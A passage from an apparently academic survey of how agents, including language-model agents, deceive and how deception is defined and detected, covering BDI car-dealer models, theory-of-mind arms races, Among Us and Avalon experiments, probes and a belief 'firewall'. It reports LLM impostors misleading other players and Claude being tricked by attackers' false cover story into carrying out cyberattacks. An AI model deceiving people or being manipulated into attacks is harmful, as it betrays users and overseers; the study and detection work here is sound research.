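believes(Ag, C) :- believes(Ag, inference(C, P)) & believes(Ag, P).
```

If agent Ag would infer C from P and believes P, the dealer concludes that Ag believes C. The sale then goes as follows:

1. The buyer asks whether the car is safe.
2. The dealer imagines answering ¬p. It assumes that the buyer would believe this, and finds nothing in its model from which the buyer would then infer b.
3. It imagines answering p. The buyer would believe p and infer b, which is what the dealer wants.
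4. The dealer estimates its chance of success at 0.51, which is high enough for this dealer, and answers that the car is safe.
5. The buyer trusts the dealer enough to add p to its beliefs, with the dealer as the source.
6. The buyer infers b and so believes that it should buy the car.

In this example the dealer lies, but the rule that produces its answer doesn't depend on what the dealer believes about p. The same answer could be bullshit or, as Sarkadi and colleagues note, the truth. The dealer might believe that the car is safe but far too expensive, and say only that it is safe. To be consistent, this dealer would have to reject the rule "if the car is safe, the buyer should buy it", which the dealer in their example accepts.

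The printed rule has no condition on whether the dealer believes b either. An honest dealer who thinks the car is both safe and worth buying would meet the same conditions and give the same answer. The rule therefore describes persuasion in general. This dealer's persuasion is deceptive only because the dealer believes ¬b, which the rule doesn't require.

### Trust, skill and confidence

Sarkadi and colleagues took parts of their model from two theories of human deception. They took two processes from Information Manipulation Theory 2, by Steven McCornack and colleagues (2014). In *pars pro toto* ("a part for the whole"), a speaker selects just enough information to convey a larger meaning. In *totum ex parte* ("the whole from a part"), a listener infers that meaning from what the speaker said and what the situation implies. The dealer does the first when it chooses an answer, and the buyer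 does the second when it infers b.

David Buller and Judee Burgoon's Interpersonal Deception Theory (1996) concerns the social limits on deception. The model includes two of these limits, the listener's trust and the deceiver's communicative skill, which here means the ability to read that trust. It omits a third, cognitive load. According to the theory, people who have to handle too much information are more likely to give themselves away.

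The dealer's confidence in its own model of the buyer completes the calculation:

estimated success = trust × skill × confidence

In the car sale, all three values are 0.8, so the estimate is 0.8³ ≈ 0.51. A "reckless" dealer tries to deceive the buyer if the estimate is at least 0.25, and a "cautious" dealer only if it is at least 0.75. A "credulous" buyer believes an answer if its trust is at least 0.25, and a "sceptical" buyer only if it is at least 0.75. A buyer whose trust is below its threshold believes the opposite of what the dealer says.

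Sarkadi and colleagues work through an example with a trust of only 0.4 and the same skill and confidence. The estimate is then 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26, and the result depends on the two agents' profiles:

| Dealer | Buyer | Dealer says | Buyer believes | Does the buyer conclude b? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | Credulous | p | p | yes, as the dealer planned |
| Reckless | Sceptical | p | ¬p | no, so the attempt fails |
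| Cautious | Credulous | ¬p | ¬p | no |
| Cautious | Sceptical | ¬p | p | yes, although the dealer was honest |

The last row shows what Sarkadi and colleagues call unintended deception. The dealer thinks a lie is too risky and admits the car is unsafe. The buyer assumes this is a lie, concludes that the car is safe and decides to buy it. Sarkadi and colleagues consider this their most significant result, and infer that scepticism can harm the sceptic.

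The result depends on assuming that a distrustful buyer believes the opposite of what it hears. If the buyer ignored the answer instead, it would have no opinion about p and would not infer b. The assumption is also implausible for moderate levels of trust. If trust measures how likely the buyer thinks an answer is to be true, a sceptical buyer that thinks an answer is 70% likely to be true will still believe the opposite.

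"Unintended deception" also conflicts with the paper's own definition of deception as an intention to make the other agent believe something false. The paper also rules out deception when the speaker could not have reasoned its way to causing the false belief. The cautious dealer wanted the buyer to believe b, but it answered honestly and expected the buyer to reject b. It would be more accurate to say that the buyer misled itself.

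In the formula for success, skill and confidence are at most 1, so the dealer's estimate can never exceed the buyer's actual trust. A dealer that reads people badly therefore always underestimates its chances, whereas a real dealer might wrongly think that the buyer trusts it. So an attempt can fail in only one of the four pairings, that of a reckless dealer with a sceptical buyer. In the other three, any estimate high enough for the dealer to attempt a lie implies enough trust for the buyer to believe it. With skill and confidence at 0.8, a cautious dealer never attempts deception, since even complete trust gives an estimate of only 0.64.

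Sarkadi and colleagues evaluated the car-dealer model by working through the possible combinations of profiles and values, not by testing it on people, so their results show only what the model's rules imply. They contrast the model with Micah Clark's "lying machine" (2010), which gives people arguments that exploit known errors in human reasoning. Clark's work included psychological studies with users, so it offers evidence about whether such a program can mislead a person.

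### An arms race in theory of mind

A more sophisticated dealer could mislead the sceptical buyer with a double bluff, by telling it truthfully that the car is unsafe. Sarkadi and colleagues note that this requires a higher order of theory of mind than their dealer has. The dealer would need beliefs about the buyer's beliefs about the dealer, such as B_i B_j B_i p, the belief that the buyer thinks the dealer believes p. To anticipate the double bluff, the buyer would have to reason one step further.

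In *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind*, Sarkadi (2023) studied this kind of escalation with a simulation called the Evolutionary Deception Game. Some agents deceive and others investigate deception, and agents of both kinds vary in their level of theory of mind. In evolutionary games, strategies that earn more become more common. Sarkadi found that investigators need to be one level above the deceivers to dominate them. If most deceivers reasoned at level 1, investigators at level 2 would have the advantage. If the deceivers then moved up to level 2, investigators would need level 3 to regain it.

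Sarkadi concludes that deception drives the emergence of higher-level theory of mind. He also finds that higher levels affect deceivers and investigators differently, and that population size and social learning influence which strategies dominate.

A simulation like this can show that an arms race is possible under particular payoffs and rules for how strategies spread, but not that real agents face those payoffs. A modeller's assumptions can also build in an advantage for deeper reasoners. In the mathematical model of *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020), a successful deceiver gets its favourite combination of both players' strategies, as long as the victim doesn't have to choose an action that is plainly bad from its own point of view. The paper acknowledges that this gives more sophisticated agents a clear advantage, which would probably be smaller if deception were less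 powerful.

Other evolutionary models give reasons to doubt that the race must continue. In *Theory of Mind*, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) found that an "informational cost" stops highly sophisticated agents from fully exploiting simpler ones in competition, and that cooperation favours lower levels of sophistication. These findings could explain why human theory of mind is limited without assuming that a more powerful brain has biological disadvantages. *Evolution of a Theory of Mind* (2024) reports that limited reasoning evolves and flourishes in the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or continue for a larger possible gain. This happens only when agents can make reasoning mistakes and higher future gains tempt them to continue.

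Studies of children provide more direct evidence that theory of mind helps people deceive. According to *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations*, children who lie better also do better on stories that test theory of mind. That is a correlation, but Xiao Pan Ding and colleagues ran an experiment in which they taught children theory-of-mind skills, and the children began to deceive. Neither finding shows that deception leads to ever deeper reasoning.

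### A buyer that hides what it wants

Schulz, Alon and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Deception and Skepticism via Theory of Mind*, examined individual levels of reasoning instead of a whole population. In their simulation, the buyer is the deceiver and sends its message by its actions. The same four researchers describe the details in a journal article, *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (2023). The interaction has three stages:

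1. The buyer walks to an apple or an orange and eats it. Its payoff is the value it places on the fruit minus the distance it walked.
2. The seller, which has seen this choice and knows the distances but not the buyer's preferences, sets a price for each fruit.
3. The buyer must buy one of the two fruits. It receives the fruit's value minus the price, and the seller receives the price.

The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the distances and the prices. The seller initially considers every value from 0 to 10 equally likely. Each agent assumes that the other reasons exactly one level below it:

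| Level | Agent | Which opponent does it expect? | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Buyer | none | It usually chooses the fruit with the higher payoff at each stage. |
| 0 | Seller | level −1 buyer | It takes the buyer's first choice as evidence of what it likes. |
| 1 | Buyer | level 0 seller | It sometimes chooses the fruit it likes less, to get a lower price later. |
| 2 | Seller | level 1 buyer | It discounts choices that could be a bluff. |
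| 3 | Buyer | level 2 seller | It has little room for new tricks and mostly acts like level 1. |

If the level −1 buyer walks 8 steps to the apple, the level 0 seller infers that the apple is worth at least about 8 to the buyer and sets a price just below that. The level 1 buyer foresees this inference. Suppose the apple is 1 step away and the orange 9, and the buyer values the apple at 0.5 and the orange at 9.5. Walking to the orange gives a payoff of 9.5 − 9 = 0.5, but reveals that the buyer values the orange highly. Bluffing by walking to the apple gives 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which is 1 less, so the bluff is worthwhile if it lowers the later price of the orange by more than 1.

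In the simulation, the level 1 buyer chooses the apple whatever its preferences if the apple is within about 2 steps. It also bluffs in less obvious ways. When the apple is 7 steps away, a level −1 buyer chooses it more often than not if it values the apple above 7, but a level 1 buyer does so only if it values the apple above about 7.5. The level 0 seller then underestimates how much the buyer likes apples and sells them too cheaply.

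The level 2 seller responds by ignoring uninformative choices. If v is the value that the buyer places on the apple and a is its first choice, the seller updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule:

P(v | a) ∝ P(a | v) × P(v)

When the apple is 1 step away, a level 1 buyer chooses it for every v. P(a | v) is therefore the same for every v, so the seller's beliefs don't change and the seller prices both fruits alike. But if the buyer walks to a distant apple, the level 2 seller takes this as strong evidence that the buyer likes apples, because a bluffer would have chosen the nearby orange.

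Alon and colleagues measure these effects with information theory. The mutual information between the buyer's preferences and its first choice measures how much the choice reveals, and is generally lower for the level 1 buyer than for the level −1 buyer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the seller's beliefs before and after the choice measures how much the seller changed those beliefs, and is zero when the seller ignores the choice. A third measure compares the buyer's behaviour with what the seller expects. The difference is much larger when the level 0 seller faces the level 1 buyer than when the level 2 seller faces the level 3 buyer.

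The benefits of deeper reasoning therefore appear to level off in this game. Deeper reasoning also takes more computation. An agent at level k that considers M possible models of the other agent has to solve M^k planning problems, so ten models at level 3 require solving 1,000. Alon and colleagues cite an estimate that people reason to an average depth of 1.6 levels.

The buyer here wants only fruit at a low price. It deceives the seller because its model of the seller predicts that deception will help it get this, not because anyone programmed it to deceive. By contrast, earlier researchers had rewarded competing agents directly for hiding their intentions, and the car dealer of Sarkadi and colleagues starts out wanting its customer to hold a false belief. Alon and colleagues stress that theory of mind produces the deception only when the two agents' interests conflict.

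The game also leaves out much of an ordinary sale, since the agents meet only once, so neither can gain a reputation, and the buyer can't leave without buying. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that the levelling off may partly reflect the level 2 seller's very cautious pricing. A less restricted environment could give the level 3 buyer more room to deceive.

### Too much suspicion

Each agent in this game is right about the other only if the other reasons exactly one level below it. A level 2 seller will treat an honest level −1 buyer's sincere choice as a possible bluff. In simulations of repeated interaction, *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (2024) found that overly cautious agents come to believe that a straightforward partner is trying to trick them, and lose money or other rewards as a result. The sceptical car buyer makes a similar mistake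 when it rejects the dealer's honest warning, although the cause is a fixed threshold for trust rather than deep reasoning.

Alon, in *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* (2026), presents this as a different pattern from Sarkadi's arms race, since additional theory of mind can harm the agent that has it. The two findings are compatible, because an investigator may need one more level of theory of mind than a deceiver but lose by using that level on an honest partner. The right level depends on the opponent, and an agent often cannot know it in advance.

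Agents that reason less deeply than their opponents have the opposite problem. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (2024) explains that such agents are formally incapable of inferring a deeper reasoner's intentions. For instance, a level 0 seller considers only level −1 buyers, so no evidence can make it suspect that the buyer is bluffing.

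The misled agent can still notice that something is wrong. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), the published version of that work, gives agents a mechanism that detects when the other's behaviour doesn't fit their predictions. An agent that detects a mismatch stops relying on its model of the other and switches to a fixed defensive strategy. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, it limits the worst loss the opponent can inflict. In games where the players' interests partly overlap, it permanently stops cooperating. The threat of this response deters more sophisticated opponents, and the mechanism led to fairer outcomes and less exploitation in both types of game.

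Such an agent doesn't need to be a level above the deceiver, or even to understand the deception. But a threat to stop cooperating works only if the deceiver expects to need that cooperation later, so a buyer that wants just one car could not deter the dealer this way.

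## Whether language-model agents can be said to lie

The definitions of lying and misleading all depend on the sender's beliefs and intentions, which a message log doesn't record. To lie, the dealer must believe that the car is unsafe (B_i ¬p). To tell a half-truth, it must also believe that the buyer takes a passed inspection as proof of safety (B_i B_j (r → p)) and intend the buyer to conclude that the car is safe. If the dealer is a Jason program, an investigator can look for these beliefs in its belief base and its model of the buyer, and for the intention among its plans.

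Now suppose the dealer is a language model with instructions to sell the car. It has no belief base. Its prompt may include a note that the brakes are faulty, but receiving a sentence isn't the same as believing it. The model could write the same message, "the car is safe", whether it was deliberately contradicting the note or had lost track of it and was producing the kind of answer that sellers usually give.

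### Protocols without sincerity conditions

Agents that run on language models typically write to each other in ordinary language instead of a structured language like FIPA-ACL, according to *G2CP* (2026). Two widely used protocols carry their messages. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, connects a language model to outside tools and data. A server lists its functions and the inputs they accept, and the model's client calls those functions. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, connects agents to each other. Each agent publishes an agent card that describes its abilities. It answers another agent's message with a message or, for longer work, with a task whose progress the other agent can follow.

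MCP and A2A both use JSON-RPC, a simple format in which one program asks another to run a procedure. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a FIPA message got its meaning from the preconditions and rational effect of its performative, whereas in MCP and A2A the language model infers the meaning from natural-language descriptions. The dealer's claim that the car passed its inspection would be text inside an A2A message, and the dealer would break no rule of the protocol by sending it without believing it.

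*Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 protocols on nine features. Three concern meaning, namely whether agents can ask for clarification, maintain a shared context, and verify plans and results. MCP has little or no explicit support for any of these. A2A explicitly supports clarification and shared context, and partially supports verification. None of the nine features is a sincerity condition or a model of what the receiver believes. Verification comes closest because it includes checking that a claim has evidence. But a dealer with a genuine inspection certificate could pass that check and still mislead the buyer.

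Putting a performative back into the message would not solve this. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) gives a made-up message with a "performative" field set to "REQUEST", and notes that the protocol still would not check whether both agents understand "New York" the same way. The protocol would not check what the sender believes either.

A2A's designers also wanted agents to be able to work together without exposing their internal logic. *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (Predoaia, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same system built once with MCP and once with A2A. One agent writes a software model from a description, a second checks its syntax, and a third checks whether it fits the description. Both checks examine only the finished model, so they don't need access to the first agent's beliefs, but they also can't distinguish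 a lie from a mistake. The same is true of checking an agent's public commitments.

A few designers still put belief into the definition of a message. In *μACP* (2026), a formal calculus for agents with limited resources, an agent can "tell" φ only if it believes φ. The condition for "ask" is less successful because, as printed, it requires the asker to want the receiver to believe φ. A buyer that asks whether the brakes are faulty would then have to want the dealer to believe that they are. A formula containing "i believes φ" also doesn't specify what would make that true of a language model.

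### Inferring belief and intention from behaviour

One answer is to define belief by what an agent does. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023) took this approach in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, partly to avoid the dispute over whether AI systems have a theory of mind. A structural causal game is a diagram of a game with several agents. It contains chance variables for the environment, decision variables for the agents' choices and utility variables for their payoffs. Arrows show which variables affect which others and what each agent observes before it decides. A modeller can change one part of the diagram to work out what an agent would have done in other circumstances.

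In their main example, army i is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only army i knows which it is. Army i defends or retreats, and army j sees this and decides whether to attack. Army j gets 1 for attacking a weak army or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. Army i gets 2 if j doesn't attack, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

At one equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own strategy, i always defends and j attacks only if i retreats. Army i's payoffs against this strategy are:

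| Type of i | Action of i | Response of j | Payoff to i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Defend | No attack | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Strong | Retreat | Attack | 0 |
| Weak | Defend | No attack | 2 |
| Weak | Retreat | Attack | 1 |

A weak i therefore does better by pretending to be strong. Let φ be "i is strong". Ward and colleagues say that i deceives j about φ if three conditions hold:

1. Army i intends to bring about j's decision. An agent intends an effect if it would have chosen differently had the effect already been certain. If j were never going to attack, a weak i would retreat and get 3 instead of 2, so i defends in order to prevent an attack.
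2. Army j believes φ, and φ is false. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it knows φ is true and would have acted differently had it known φ was false. Army j never attacks, just as if it knew i was strong, but it would attack if it knew i was weak.
3. Army i does not believe φ. It defends whether it is strong or weak, so its behaviour doesn't respond to φ.

When i is weak, all three conditions hold. The definition excludes a submarine that honestly reports the position of a minefield over a noisy channel, because it may give its partner a false belief but doesn't intend to. It also excludes a tennis umpire who mistakenly calls a ball in, because the umpire intends the player to believe the call but believes it too.

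Army i's behaviour doesn't respond to ¬φ either, so the third condition strangely implies that a weak army has no belief on the matter, even if it knows it is weak. Van Ditmarsch would then classify its message as a bluff, not a lie. The definition can therefore identify deception but often can't distinguish a liar from an agent that doesn't care about the truth.

It also counts cases where the sender only preserves a false belief. Army j starts out 90% sure that army i is strong, and seeing i defend doesn't change this because i would defend whether it was strong or weak. By not retreating, a weak i keeps j from learning the truth. Philosophers disagree about whether that is enough for deception.

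Unlike the formulas for lies and half-truths, the definition doesn't refer to the content of a message, so it can cover a misleading truth. Suppose the dealer has to pay for each copy of the inspection certificate and shows one only to hesitant buyers, whether or not the car is safe. If a buyer then buys an unsafe car that it would have refused had it known the car was unsafe, the dealer has deceived the buyer. The dealer doesn't need the belief B_i B_j (r → p), so a program that had only learned by trial and error that certificates sell cars would qualify, though it couldn't tell a half-truth as Sakama and colleagues define it. But if the certificate were free, the dealer might show it to everyone, including buyers who had already decided, and its behavior would then fail the test for intention.

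Ward and colleagues support the definition with worked examples, not experiments on trained systems. They acknowledge that an agent's behaviour may not reveal its beliefs and intentions, and that a yes-or-no notion of belief is less precise than a continuous one. Still, the approach suits language models in that an operator can rerun the same model with one sentence of its prompt changed, which nobody can do with a human seller. If the dealer stops calling the car safe when told in its prompt that the buyer has already paid, that is some evidence that it made the claim to get the sale.

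### Evidence from inside the network

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers its network computes while it processes text. For example, they can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether a statement is true. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises this work. Some studies suggest that a network can contain signals related to the truth even when its output is false. Others find that its representations shift when it is told to deceive.

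If such a signal were reliable, it could help distinguish a lie from an honest mistake, because a lying dealer's activations would indicate "unsafe" while it wrote "safe". But Li and colleagues stress that these signals are not explicit belief variables. A network uses the same numbers to represent many features, so it is hard to separate what a sentence means from whether the model treats it as true and why the model produces it. Signals of the model's confidence in its answers can also change when its instructions change.

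The same sensitivity causes trouble for behavioural tests. According to Li and colleagues, small changes in context can redirect a model's output without any change in belief that an observer could trace. If the dealer answers differently after an edit to its prompt, the new wording may have caused the difference, so a tester would need to try many versions of the same edit. The two kinds of evidence compare as follows:

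| Question | Behaviour under changed conditions | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Does the sender believe φ is false? | Only a belief that affects its choices is visible | A signal may exist even if the output doesn't reflect it |
| Does it have a belief about the receiver? | Its message should change when the receiver's beliefs change | A probe would have to find this belief separately |
| Does it intend the result? | It should choose differently if the result is already certain | Intentions overlap with other features |
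| What does the tester need? | The ability to run the agent again | Access to the network itself |

A probe also shows only that information is present. The network may contain a signal that the car is unsafe but not use it to write the reply. The behavioural test detects that something affected the reply, but not what the network represented at the time. Agreement between the two would be better evidence of a lie than either alone.

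### Tests of theory of mind

To tell a half-truth, the model also needs a belief about what the receiver believes. Psychologists test children's ability to form such beliefs with stories in which a character believes something false, and many researchers have given similar stories to language models. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) collected 46 types of task into 8,513 multiple-choice items and tested 22 models released between 2023 and late 2025. The early Llama 2 models answered 45–55% correctly, while the best models, such as GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, exceeded 80%. On tasks from earlier benchmarks, most questions had an average accuracy of 90–100%.

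Accuracy was lower on beliefs about beliefs than on first-order beliefs. On tasks about what another person can see, median accuracy was only about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Tong and colleagues suspect that models do well on some tasks by matching patterns in their training text.

Even a perfect score would not show that a model tells half-truths, because such a test asks the model what a character believes. To tell a half-truth, a dealer has to use its belief about the buyer to choose what to say, without being asked for that belief. Li and colleagues report a related criticism, that many theory-of-mind benchmarks test literal prediction and not whether a model adapts to its partner. A better test would follow Ward and colleagues' approach and change only the prompt's description of the buyer's rule of thumb. A dealer that exploits the rule should then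 stop mentioning the inspection to buyers who don't hold it.

### Impostors in *Among Us*

Games with hidden roles let researchers observe what models say when the models have a reason to mislead. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) reports on 1,100 games of a text version of *Among Us*, 100 in each of 11 configurations. Each game had four to eight players, all controlled by copies of one model, Llama 3.2. Most players are crewmates, who win by finishing their tasks or by voting out all the impostors. The impostors kill crewmates and win when the two groups are equal in number.

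Each agent received its secret role, a description of its surroundings and a list of possible actions. Nobody told the impostors exactly how to deceive. When an agent found a body or called an emergency meeting, the survivors spoke for three rounds and then voted. Milkowski and Weninger used another model, Gemini, to sort the 34,882 valid utterances from these meetings into types from speech act theory:

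| Type | Example from the study | Crewmates | Impostors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | "Let's all check Electrical next." | 99.3% | 98.1% |
| Representative | "I saw Red in Storage right before the report." | 0.5% | 1.7% |

Promises and expressions of feeling made up the small remainder. The agents had no formal performatives, so these labels are a reader's interpretation of free text. A lie has to be an assertion, and assertions belong to the representative type, so on these figures fewer than one in fifty of the impostors' utterances could have been lies. An impostor that suggests checking Electrical to send the others away from a body hasn't asserted anything, though it may well mislead them.

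The speech-act labels are less reliable than this precision suggests. In a sample of 50 utterances, two human coders agreed on 72%, and Gemini agreed with the humans at the same rate. Gemini then labelled the full set three times, and only 40.9% of utterances got the same label each time. Milkowski and Weninger call the consistency high because at least two of the three labels nearly always matched. But if every run had found 98% directives, all three labels would have matched for at least 94% of utterances, so at least one run must have found a much lower share of directives.

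They also conclude that impostors made more factual claims when under suspicion. However, representatives made up 1.2% of impostors' utterances before an ejection, compared with 1.7% overall.

Gemini separately sorted the utterances by form of deception, using categories based on Interpersonal Deception Theory:

| Form | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Equivocation | Vague or noncommittal language that misleads | 91.2% |
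| Falsification | Stating something known to be false | 2.2% |
| Concealment | Leaving out relevant facts | 0.7% |
| Unclassified or missing | Incomplete or unreadable output | 6.0% |

These labels were more stable, with all three runs agreeing in 87.2% of cases. Milkowski and Weninger infer that the models prefer ambiguity to outright lies, perhaps because safety training penalises false statements more than vague ones. Equivocation rose with the number of ejections (a correlation of about 0.57), and they interpret this as a response to suspicion. But games with more ejections also have more meetings, and so more talk of every kind. No form of deception reliably predicted who won.

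Some of the many statements classed as equivocation may not be deceptive. The scheme has no category for honest speech, and Milkowski and Weninger also report results for crewmates, who have much less to hide. In their example of equivocation, a player says it was near Storage but "didn't really see what happened". A crewmate who saw nothing could honestly say the same. To call the statement misleading, a coder would have to know what the speaker had seen and what it wanted the others to believe.

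The game's logs could provide part of this. They contain each agent's prompt, so a researcher could compare an alibi with the location given in the prompt. A contradiction would show that the agent had information against its own statement, which a reader can't infer from the dialogue alone. The contradiction wouldn't show that the agent had used the information. Each agent also wrote out its "thinking process" before acting, but the model generated this text too, so it isn't a direct record of belief. The results come from a single model, released in 2024, and Milkowski and Weninger acknowledge that other models might behave differently.

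### Inferring what a speaker wants its listener to believe

Agents can also be victims of deception. In one case, attackers told the model Claude that it worked for a legitimate cybersecurity company, and Claude carried out cyberattacks for them. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites this case as a reason to train models that detect deception. It defines deceiving as intentionally leading a target "to form or keep a belief that the agent believes false", to advance the agent's own goal. The word "keep" covers a case the half-truth formula missed, in which the dealer mentions the inspection to stop a buyer from doubting that the car is safe.

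Their data come from a simplified version of the game *Avalon*. Three players are Good and two are Evil, and only the Evil players know who is who. In each round, a leader chooses a team, and each member secretly plays a pass or fail card. A single fail card makes the quest fail. The players then discuss what happened, and one Good player, the Investigator, tries to identify the two Evil players.

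Instead of labelling existing dialogue, Saad and colleagues fixed the roles and results of 250 games and assigned every other player a tactic before a model wrote its lines. The 37 tactics form a grid. The rows describe the speaker's relation to the truth, and the columns describe its social goal, from cooperative to adversarial:

| Relation to the truth | A cooperative tactic | An adversarial tactic |
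|---|---|---|
| Transparent | Evidence sharing | Truthful misdirection |
| Framing by omission or emphasis | Pragmatic silence | Strategic omission |
| Careless about the truth | Noisy sincerity | Confusion tactics |
| Counterfactual | Honest mistake | Hard lying |

The rows roughly match sincere statements, half-truths, bullshit and lies, and the columns add the speaker's aim. The last row doesn't quite match lies, because Saad and colleagues define it as asserting what the speaker knows to be false, which excludes an honest mistake. Assigning tactics in advance removes the need to guess the intention behind an utterance from its wording. But the intention belongs to a character in the game. The model wrote the character's lie because it was instructed to and, much like a novelist, had nobody to deceive.

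For each of the 1,000 rounds, another model wrote the Investigator's reasoning without seeing the roles. In it, the Investigator considers whether each player might be Good or Evil, gives a level of suspicion and states what the player believes. For strongly suspected players, the Investigator adds what the player wants the Investigator to believe, and why. With the suspect as i and the Investigator as j, the belief about what the player wants has the form B_j I_i B_j φ. A FIPA receiver draws a conclusion of the same form under property 4 but, unlike the Investigator, also has to assume that the sender is sincere.

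The reasoning correctly identified both Evil players in 233 of the 250 games (93.2%). This figure is partly a result of selection, because a judging model had chosen between two versions of the reasoning for each round. When both versions met all its criteria, as they did in 79.1% of cases, it chose the one closer to the true roles. Two people who didn't know the roles chose the same version in 97 of 100 pairs and usually agreed with the judge, but they compared the quality of the reasoning and did not check anyone's real beliefs.

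Saad and colleagues used 225 games to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, first to imitate the reasoning and then with rewards for criteria such as correct suspicions. One version also learned to name each player's tactic. They tested the detectors on the other 25 games and on 20 games between people. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls both when a detector misses an Evil player and when it accuses a Good one:

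| Detector | Both Evil players named, held-out games | F1, held-out games | Both named, human games | F1 per round, human games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, prompt for reasoning | 24% | 0.58 | 40% | 0.46 |
| Untrained, prompt for reasoning and tactics | 48% | 0.72 | 20% | 0.43 |
| Best version trained on reasoning | 64% | 0.86 | 40% | 0.60 |
| Best version trained on reasoning and tactics | 72% | 0.88 | 35% | 0.58 |

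The best detector, an 8-billion-parameter model, solved 18 of the 25 held-out games, as many as Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 16, Gemini 3.1 Pro 14 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 12. This is a strong result for a model of that size, but the lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is two games, and Saad and colleagues trained that version only once. It had also trained on dialogue from the same generators, while the larger models had not.

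On the human games, training improved the scores for individual rounds but not always the final verdict. The two versions in the table named both Evil players in 40% and 35% of these games. Saad and colleagues haven't tested the detectors outside *Avalon*.

The detectors identify Evil players rather than lies. An Evil player often has good reason to tell the truth, and a Good player can say something false by mistake. A buyer with such a detector might usefully learn that the dealer is working against it, but not whether "the car passed its inspection" is true. The tests also didn't measure whether an agent with a detector makes better decisions.

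### Recording beliefs where an inspector can find them

Li and colleagues propose giving language-model agents something like a belief base again. They avoid the question of what a model really believes by defining a belief as an evidence-based commitment that the system stores, updates and allows to influence its actions. Each belief in their Explicit Belief Multi-Agent System (EB-MAS) is a node in a graph with five attributes:

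b = (v, u, e, s, r)

Here v is the strength of the belief, u its uncertainty, e the evidence for it, s the reliability of the source and r how vulnerable the belief is to manipulation. A language model translates each incoming message into proposed changes to the graph. A "cognitive firewall" then blocks any large change that depends on a vulnerable belief without enough evidence. For example, if an assistant describes a risky investment as one that "visionary leaders" accept, the firewall should stop the user's desire to be a visionary from lowering the recorded risk.

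The system also gives less weight to a group's opinion if the sources aren't independent or seem to be coordinating. This should limit the influence of the supporters a dealer could invent in da Silva and colleagues' system, since every report of those supporters came from the dealer.

Li and colleagues tested a prototype of their firewall on two benchmarks. On 1,013 cases of deception involving images and text, a judging model rated 67.92% of the direct responses unsafe, compared with 8.19% with the firewall. The firewall wrongly blocked 1% of harmless cases. On 400 attacks through tools and memory, the rate at which the agent chose the attacker's tool fell from 6.5% to zero. The firewall also reduced manipulation in simulations. Li and colleagues chose the random processes in these simulations themselves, so the results mainly show what their assumptions imply.

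An inspector looking for lies would need to know whether the graph records the beliefs that determine what the agent says. The benchmarks measure whether the firewall blocks bad outcomes and don't test this. In AgentSpeak, the interpreter consults the belief base when it chooses a plan, so the stored beliefs help cause the message. In EB-MAS, a language model writes the entries, and information it never recorded may also influence the message. If the dealer says the car is safe but its graph contains "the car is unsafe", the message contradicts the record. If the graph also contains "the car is safe", the dealer may be sincere, or the record may be wrong.

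A practical test would be to edit the graph and see whether the agent's messages change accordingly. If deleting "the car is unsafe" did not change what the dealer said, the entry would not be evidence of a lie. If it did, the entry would satisfy part of Ward and colleagues' definition of belief, and the inspector could read it directly.

The same record could reveal a half-truth. Li and colleagues want an agent to simulate how a message would change another agent's beliefs, and to choose its message by comparing the result with its goal. A dealer that worked this way would have to record that the buyer takes a passed inspection to mean the car is safe. Someone examining the record could then find the buyer's belief alongside the dealer's own belief that the car is unsafe and the goal the dealer was pursuing. The buyer sees only the message and has no access to this record.

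Making these beliefs explicit carries risks. Li and colleagues warn that the extra layer could accumulate errors or block legitimate messages, and that a system that estimates how easily someone's beliefs can change threatens that person's mental privacy. A dealer that kept such estimates about its customers would leave better evidence of its methods, but it would also know which customers were easiest to mislead.
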